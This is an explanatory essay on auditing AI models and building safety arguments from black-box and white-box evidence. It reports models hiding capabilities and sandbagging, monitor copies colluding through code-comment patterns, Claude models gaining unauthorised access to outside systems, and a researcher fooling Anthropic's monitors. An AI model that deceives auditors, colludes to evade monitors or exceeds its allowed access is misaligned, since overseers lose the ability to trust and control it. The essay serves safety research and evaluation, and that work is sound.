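Some of the models that gave no explanation may have been damaged rather than withholding one. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that a sample of them had lost some of their general ability to converse. The researchers then planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in medical models and audited 163 of them. White-box tools helped the auditor find the race bias, but honesty steering made the auditor slightly worse at finding the age bias. Black-box auditing worked better when the model's written reasoning mentioned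 the bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79.

White-box tools seem to have a clearer advantage when the aim is to find the motive behind several odd behaviours. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes such a test on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, using the method that turns activations into text. The software company MindStudio, in *An NLA-Equipped Auditor Found Hidden Model Motivations 12–15% of the Time*, reports a success rate of 12–15% with the method and under 3% without it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the method's false claims but found that training it for too long can make it worse at some auditing tasks.

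### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

Most of these planted behaviours appear in ordinary replies whether or not the model recognises a test, which favours black-box tools. On AuditBench, the investigator found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs just by chatting with the model. A model that behaved well in tests it recognised would give the investigator much less evidence in its replies, though its activations might still reveal the behaviour. The closest case here is Cedar, which hid its ability in every test without the password. Transcripts and prompts failed on Cedar, and the probes gave the best early evidence.

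White-box tools have an artificial advantage too. As with the sleeper agents, planting a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning may make it unusually easy to detect in the activations. In an earlier draft of the secret-knowledge study, two kinds of model were trained without unrelated conversations mixed in, and white-box tools did unrealistically well at finding the secret word.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method matters. They planted harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion weights, and matched the versions on how often they showed each behaviour. An activation oracle led to the right answer 41.1% of the time for models trained directly, 16.3% for models that had learned by imitating another model's outputs, and 10.8% for models that had learned the behaviour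 as part of their normal later training. The best results usually came from comparing the model's activations with those of a version without the behaviour, but an auditor of a new commercial model may not have such a version.

Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to test any tool fairly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with the untrained Qwen3-14B. Only 7 showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the untrained model. AuditBench's main results come from the Llama versions, which all showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

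The bias towards black-box tools seems more serious for a model that hides its aims during tests, because the evidence those tools rely on could disappear altogether. The size of this bias is unknown, so nobody can correct the AuditBench scores for it. A better comparison would use models that acquired a harmful behaviour in ordinary training and hide it when they recognise a test, alongside harmless models with odd habits. None of these studies does all of this, though *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) does part of it by trying prefilling, steering and deception probes on censored Chinese models, whose concealment the researchers did not plant.

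## Building a safety argument from both kinds of evidence

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to manage its servers. The agent would install updates, restart crashed programs and free up space on full disks, mostly without human approval. The company worries most about permanently losing its customers' data, so it wants a safety argument covering that risk before it gives the agent any passwords.

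### A worked example

The top claim should name the system, the setting, the period and the harm, because nobody could test a claim as vague as "the agent is safe". In this case, the claim could be that version 4 of the agent, working on this network, has less than a 1% chance of permanently destroying customer data in the next six months.

Ordinary testing alone can't support this claim. Suppose engineers replay 3,000 real jobs on a copy of the network, and the agent never deletes anything it shouldn't. By the rule of three, it might still make a bad deletion in one job out of 1,000. At 200 jobs a day, it will do about 36,000 jobs in six months, so it could make about 36 bad deletions despite its perfect test record.

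The engineers therefore argue for three narrower claims. In the table, "red team" means a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

| Claim | Black-box evidence | White-box evidence | Assumption linking evidence to claim | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot cause the harm | A red team with the agent's permissions fails to erase the backups | Inspection of the code that guards the backups; retraining brings out no hidden skill at breaking in | The real network has the same barriers as the test network | A wrong setting, or a route the red team missed |
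| It would not try | It leaves customer data alone even when deleting it would finish the job | Probes find no sign of deception; weakening test recognition doesn't change its behaviour | Whatever guides its choices in tests also guides them in use | Test recognition, a hidden trigger, or a mistaken belief that the data is disposable |
| The engineers tested it as the company will use it | The replayed jobs match real ones in kind and frequency | Activations on live jobs resemble those on test jobs | Neither the agent nor its work changes afterwards | A new model version, new tools, or hostile text in a file it reads |

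If the agent really can't destroy the data, its goals don't matter for this harm. Suppose a separate service keeps daily backups that the agent has no permission to alter. This protects against accidents as well as sabotage, and the service is ordinary software, short enough for someone to read or even verify. If the agent made 36 bad deletions, the backups would have to fail less than about once in 3,600 cases to keep the overall risk under 1%.

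Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, recommend a similar design for machines such as automated cars. They see no way to get hard evidence that a learned component will behave as intended in every situation. Their designs therefore rely on supervising systems around it for safety, with a simple conventional system as the final safeguard.

Barriers can fail because of ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which testers told Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, including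 those containing the fourth incident, and Anthropic discovered the gap only while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. An argument that these models couldn't reach real systems would have been wrong from the start, and nobody could have discovered the error by studying the models' weights.

To support the claim that the agent would not try, the engineers need to compare possible models of its goal. The agent might aim to keep the company's services running, or it might aim only to make alerts go away. Deleting old logs from a full disk serves both goals. The goals call for different actions when the only large files left on the disk are customer records, so the engineers would learn more from one test of that situation than from another thousand routine jobs.

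If the agent deletes the records in that test, white-box analysis may help explain why. Engineers could use a probe to check whether the activations distinguish customer records from temporary files. If they don't, the agent may have misidentified the files, and clearer labels might be a better remedy than retraining its goals. The problem is more serious if the activations do distinguish them, because the agent may have deleted records it had correctly identified.

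The engineers can also train a classifier to distinguish the agent's activations on test jobs from those on live jobs. If it succeeds, they should find out which difference it relies on. The difference could be harmless, such as an old date in the replayed files, but the agent could also be using it to recognise tests.

### The proposals of 2024

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out four kinds of argument that developers could use as AI became more capable:

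- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- **Control:** it couldn't do so given the restrictions around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

In the example, the argument that relies on backups is a control argument, and the claim that the agent would not try is a trustworthiness argument. Clymer and colleagues also want developers to assess each part of a system separately and then look for harm from interactions between the parts. For example, two agents that could not destroy a customer's data alone might do so together if one marks old accounts as closed and the other erases the backups of closed accounts.

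Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen specific arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would work for much more powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three. Arguments based on monitoring and on reasoning that the model writes out in text were among the three best, and neither requires anyone to interpret activations. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that reviewers hear a "risk case" against the system, as in a trial.

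Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, concentrated on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. They broke the risk into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes).

Their worked example is an imaginary agent that prepares training data for other models. It might alter payment addresses in the data so that a future model sends customers' money to the agent's own account. The agent succeeds about half the time when someone instructs it to do this, so its developer can't argue inability and has to rely on monitoring:

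1. A weaker model scores the agent's outputs, and people review the most suspicious 0.5%. The red team shows that this monitor misses subtle attacks.
2. A copy of the agent's own model replaces the weaker one. The red team gets the two copies to collude through patterns in code comments.
3. The developer adds probes that read the agent's activations. The combined monitor now misses 1% of attacks, and human reviewers miss 0.5% of those it flags.

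The share of attacks that escape notice is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.01495, or about 1.5%.

Half of these fail because of the agent's own mistakes, which leaves a risk of about 0.75% that the developer accepts.

The safety argument succeeds here only because of the white-box evidence, but all the numbers are hypothetical. Balesni and colleagues note that nobody had validated probes in the way their example requires. They also don't let the red team train its attacks against the probes, because they think the defenders could not win if it did.

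Evidence about the agent's intentions serves only as extra support in the safety argument. In the example, the agent faces 1,000 honeypots and behaves well in 99.9% of them. But a scheming agent might misbehave at only one good opportunity in 10,000. It would have about a 90% chance of behaving well in all 1,000 honeypots, and would still misbehave about 100 times in a million real opportunities.

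### Evidence that fails together

In the last step of that calculation, Balesni and colleagues halve the 1.5% because the agent fails in half of its attacks. This assumes that undetected attacks fail as often as the rest, which is questionable because they may be the ones the agent carries out most carefully. If all of them worked, the risk would be 1.5% instead of 0.75%.

The same kind of mistake is easy to make when combining black-box and white-box evidence. Suppose the server company has a judge model label 1,000 test transcripts as safe or harmful, then trains a probe on those labels. The agent sometimes deletes customer records under the heading "cache clean-up", and the judge labels these transcripts safe. The probe then learns to give their activations a low score, even if those activations clearly represent the deleted data as customer records. If the probe later agrees with the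 judge on 95% of new transcripts, that mainly shows it has learned to copy the judge. Random labelling errors matter less because they tend to average out, but the probe can learn a consistent error.

The effect on the company's confidence can be large. Suppose it begins with a 10% suspicion that the agent has a harmful habit. The judge would miss the habit 10% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result from the judge, the suspicion falls to

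(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%.

If the probe also misses the habit 10% of the time, but independently of the judge, a second clean result reduces the suspicion to about 0.11%. If the probe misses the habit whenever the judge does, the suspicion stays at 1.1%.

The engineers should therefore measure how often the probe catches what the judge misses, which is more informative than the probe's overall accuracy. This requires some cases where they know the answer without the judge, such as planted behaviours or deletions that a person has traced through the logs. For the same reason, Balesni and colleagues train their hypothetical probes on different data than they use for the monitor.

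Separate claims can also depend on each other. If the agent fails to break into the backup service in a test, it may lack the skill or be hiding it. If the engineers dismiss the possibility that it is hiding the skill on the grounds that it has no harmful aims, their evidence that it cannot cause the harm depends on their evidence that it would not try.

### Developers' risk reports

Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's policy didn't yet require such a report for a model that capable, so no decision depended on it. The company rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". According to Anthropic, an internal review team and METR agreed with this rating but questioned some of the evidence and reasoning.

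The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, which the company was already using heavily for its own coding and research. To argue that the model has no dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across situations, Anthropic makes three claims:

- Its training methods are unlikely to produce such goals.
- Its assessment of the model found no evidence of them.
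- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment.

Anthropic says that none of these is enough alone.

Internal evidence has a modest part in this argument. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks examining the model. Anthropic thinks they would probably have found a harmful goal that was active in many contexts, but probably not one that was inactive in the contexts they studied. The company says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to settle the question by studying a model in isolation. Most of the evidence comes from simulated scenarios, real use, knowledge of the training process and experience with earlier models.

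White-box methods were more important for checking the behavioural tests. Anthropic's argument depended on a set of evaluations, most of which it ran both with and without steering against test recognition. Anthropic still called test recognition the biggest challenge for its assessments.

A black-box experiment supported a claim about Opus 4.6's internal reasoning. Anthropic argues that the model can't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so people could see an elaborate plan for sabotage. The written reasoning might contain a hidden code, but the model solved mathematics problems just as well when experimenters replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it apparently wasn't relying on one. But meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" helped the model a little, which means it can do some useful work that the text doesn't show.

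Some of this evidence is dependent in the ways described above. Claude models graded many of the tests and could in principle have covered for one another. Anthropic's staff spent tens of hours checking transcripts by hand in key settings and saw no sign of this, but they read only a handful from one of the sabotage tests. Anthropic also says it is hard to rule out that the model deliberately underperformed on tests of sabotage skills. It considers this unlikely partly because it believes its training methods are unlikely to produce harmful goals, so its evidence about the model's abilities depends partly on its evidence about the model's goals.

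The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the training of the current models, and the assessment of those models. Anthropic says each line makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify "very unlikely" only if they don't share the same weaknesses. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, this could weaken both the current assessment and the reassuring record of earlier models.

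Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if a model did have such misalignment. Much of the argument therefore depends on the claim that the model would not try to cause such harm. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues considered the science behind such claims too immature for a core safety argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would argue that models were unable to cause catastrophic harm, and that this argument would stop working as models improved. It also warned that the alternatives lacked established methods. The methods have improved, but models have become far more capable, and the claim that a model would not try is still the hardest to support.

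### The case for more than queries

An outsider needs access to the evidence to check such an argument. Casper and colleagues give several reasons, some stronger than others, why querying the model isn't enough.

An auditor testing a system from outside can't tell which component caused a behavior. If the server agent doesn't run a dangerous command, the model may have declined, or a filter may have blocked it. The difference matters if someone later removes the filter. This is a strong argument for giving auditors more access, but not necessarily access to the weights, since they could query a version without the filter.

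A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Keeping the tests secret reduces this problem, and a white-box auditor may also be able to see whether the flaw remains.

Black-box explanations are often unreliable. A model's account of its own decision may not match how it made the decision, and methods that change the input and measure the effect on the output can misidentify the cause. White-box explanations can also be wrong, as interchange tests on random networks have shown.

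Gradients make it easier to search for inputs that cause failures. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by gradient search on an open model and also worked on these closed ones. They accept that black-box attacks on language models can be competitive. But gradient searches find different failures, including strings of apparent gibberish that no human tester would think to type. An attacker could hide such a string in a log file that the server agent reads.

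An auditor with the weights can also attack the activations directly. If the model behaves well despite every small change to them, the result may cover many inputs nobody has thought of. But some of the altered states may never occur in real use, so a failure can be a false alarm.

The need to test fine-tuning is one of the strongest arguments for giving auditors more than black-box access. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a language model's safety training, which matters if customers can fine-tune the model or someone steals it. An auditor who can't fine-tune the model can't measure how easily this happens. Retraining also produced the clearest evidence of deliberate underperformance in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game.

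Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, code and training data. The developer's code can spare auditors weeks of recreating a fine-tuning set-up, and its internal test results show which areas it has neglected. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked, and nobody could have traced it to those datasets by querying a model.

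The interpretability argument for giving auditors more than black-box access looks weaker than it did in 2024, because black-box tools have since beaten white-box ones in AuditBench, the largest comparison on planted behaviours. The arguments based on fine-tuning, separate components and documents don't depend on anyone being able to interpret activations.

### Objections to deeper access

In 2021, Google lobbied the European Union over a draft of the AI Act, claiming that "there will always be better methods" of checking how an AI system performs than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The word "always" makes it much too strong, but Google had a point about source code, which mostly describes how to train and run a model, while the rule the model has learned is in its weights. This doesn't show that auditors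 have no use for the weights.

Theft is a more serious objection. Whoever copies the weights of a leading model gets a very expensive product for nothing and can remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can use white-box methods without being able to copy the weights:

- The developer can provide an interface through which auditors run their own procedures on the model. Auditors might first develop them on a mock version that they can inspect freely.
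- Auditors can work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites in person.
- Contracts and laws can punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

The interface is hard to secure because an auditor who records the inputs and outputs of one layer for enough prompts may be able to calculate the layer's weights with ordinary algebra. The developer therefore has to limit what auditors can take away, and Casper and colleagues say that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is an open problem. They also note that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk to its trade secrets than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

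Some engineers instead define safety by what a system does. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that much of the safety analysis for an automated car should be the same whether or not its software is learned. In their example, a car passes a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian hidden behind them is about to step out. Before choosing any software, engineers can identify the danger and require the car to go slowly enough to stop. They work out later what this means for a learned component, which may need, for example, training images with the hidden areas labelled.

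This is good advice for the server company too. "Never destroy the last copy of a customer's data" is a sensible rule whether a person, a script or an AI agent does the work, and the engineers should write it down before they look at any activations. But Nolte and colleagues don't claim that external tests are enough. They accept that large networks are opaque, which makes it harder to assess their structure the way engineers assess conventional software. Their approach also requires someone to specify safe behaviour, which is much easier for a car passing parked vehicles than for an agent that can run almost any command.

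### What outside evaluators get

Access can vary considerably even between the same evaluator and developer, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided unredacted drafts and answered requests for further non-public evidence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions.

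Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted any. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

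Access to a company's safeguards can be as useful as access to its models. In METR (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat, but this conclusion depends on the models needing to write out their plans where a monitor can read them.

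Most outside evaluators have no right to the access they would need to gather both kinds of evidence. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find a suitable evaluator. After release, they also agree to give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning. These commitments are valuable, but this access need not include the model's activations.
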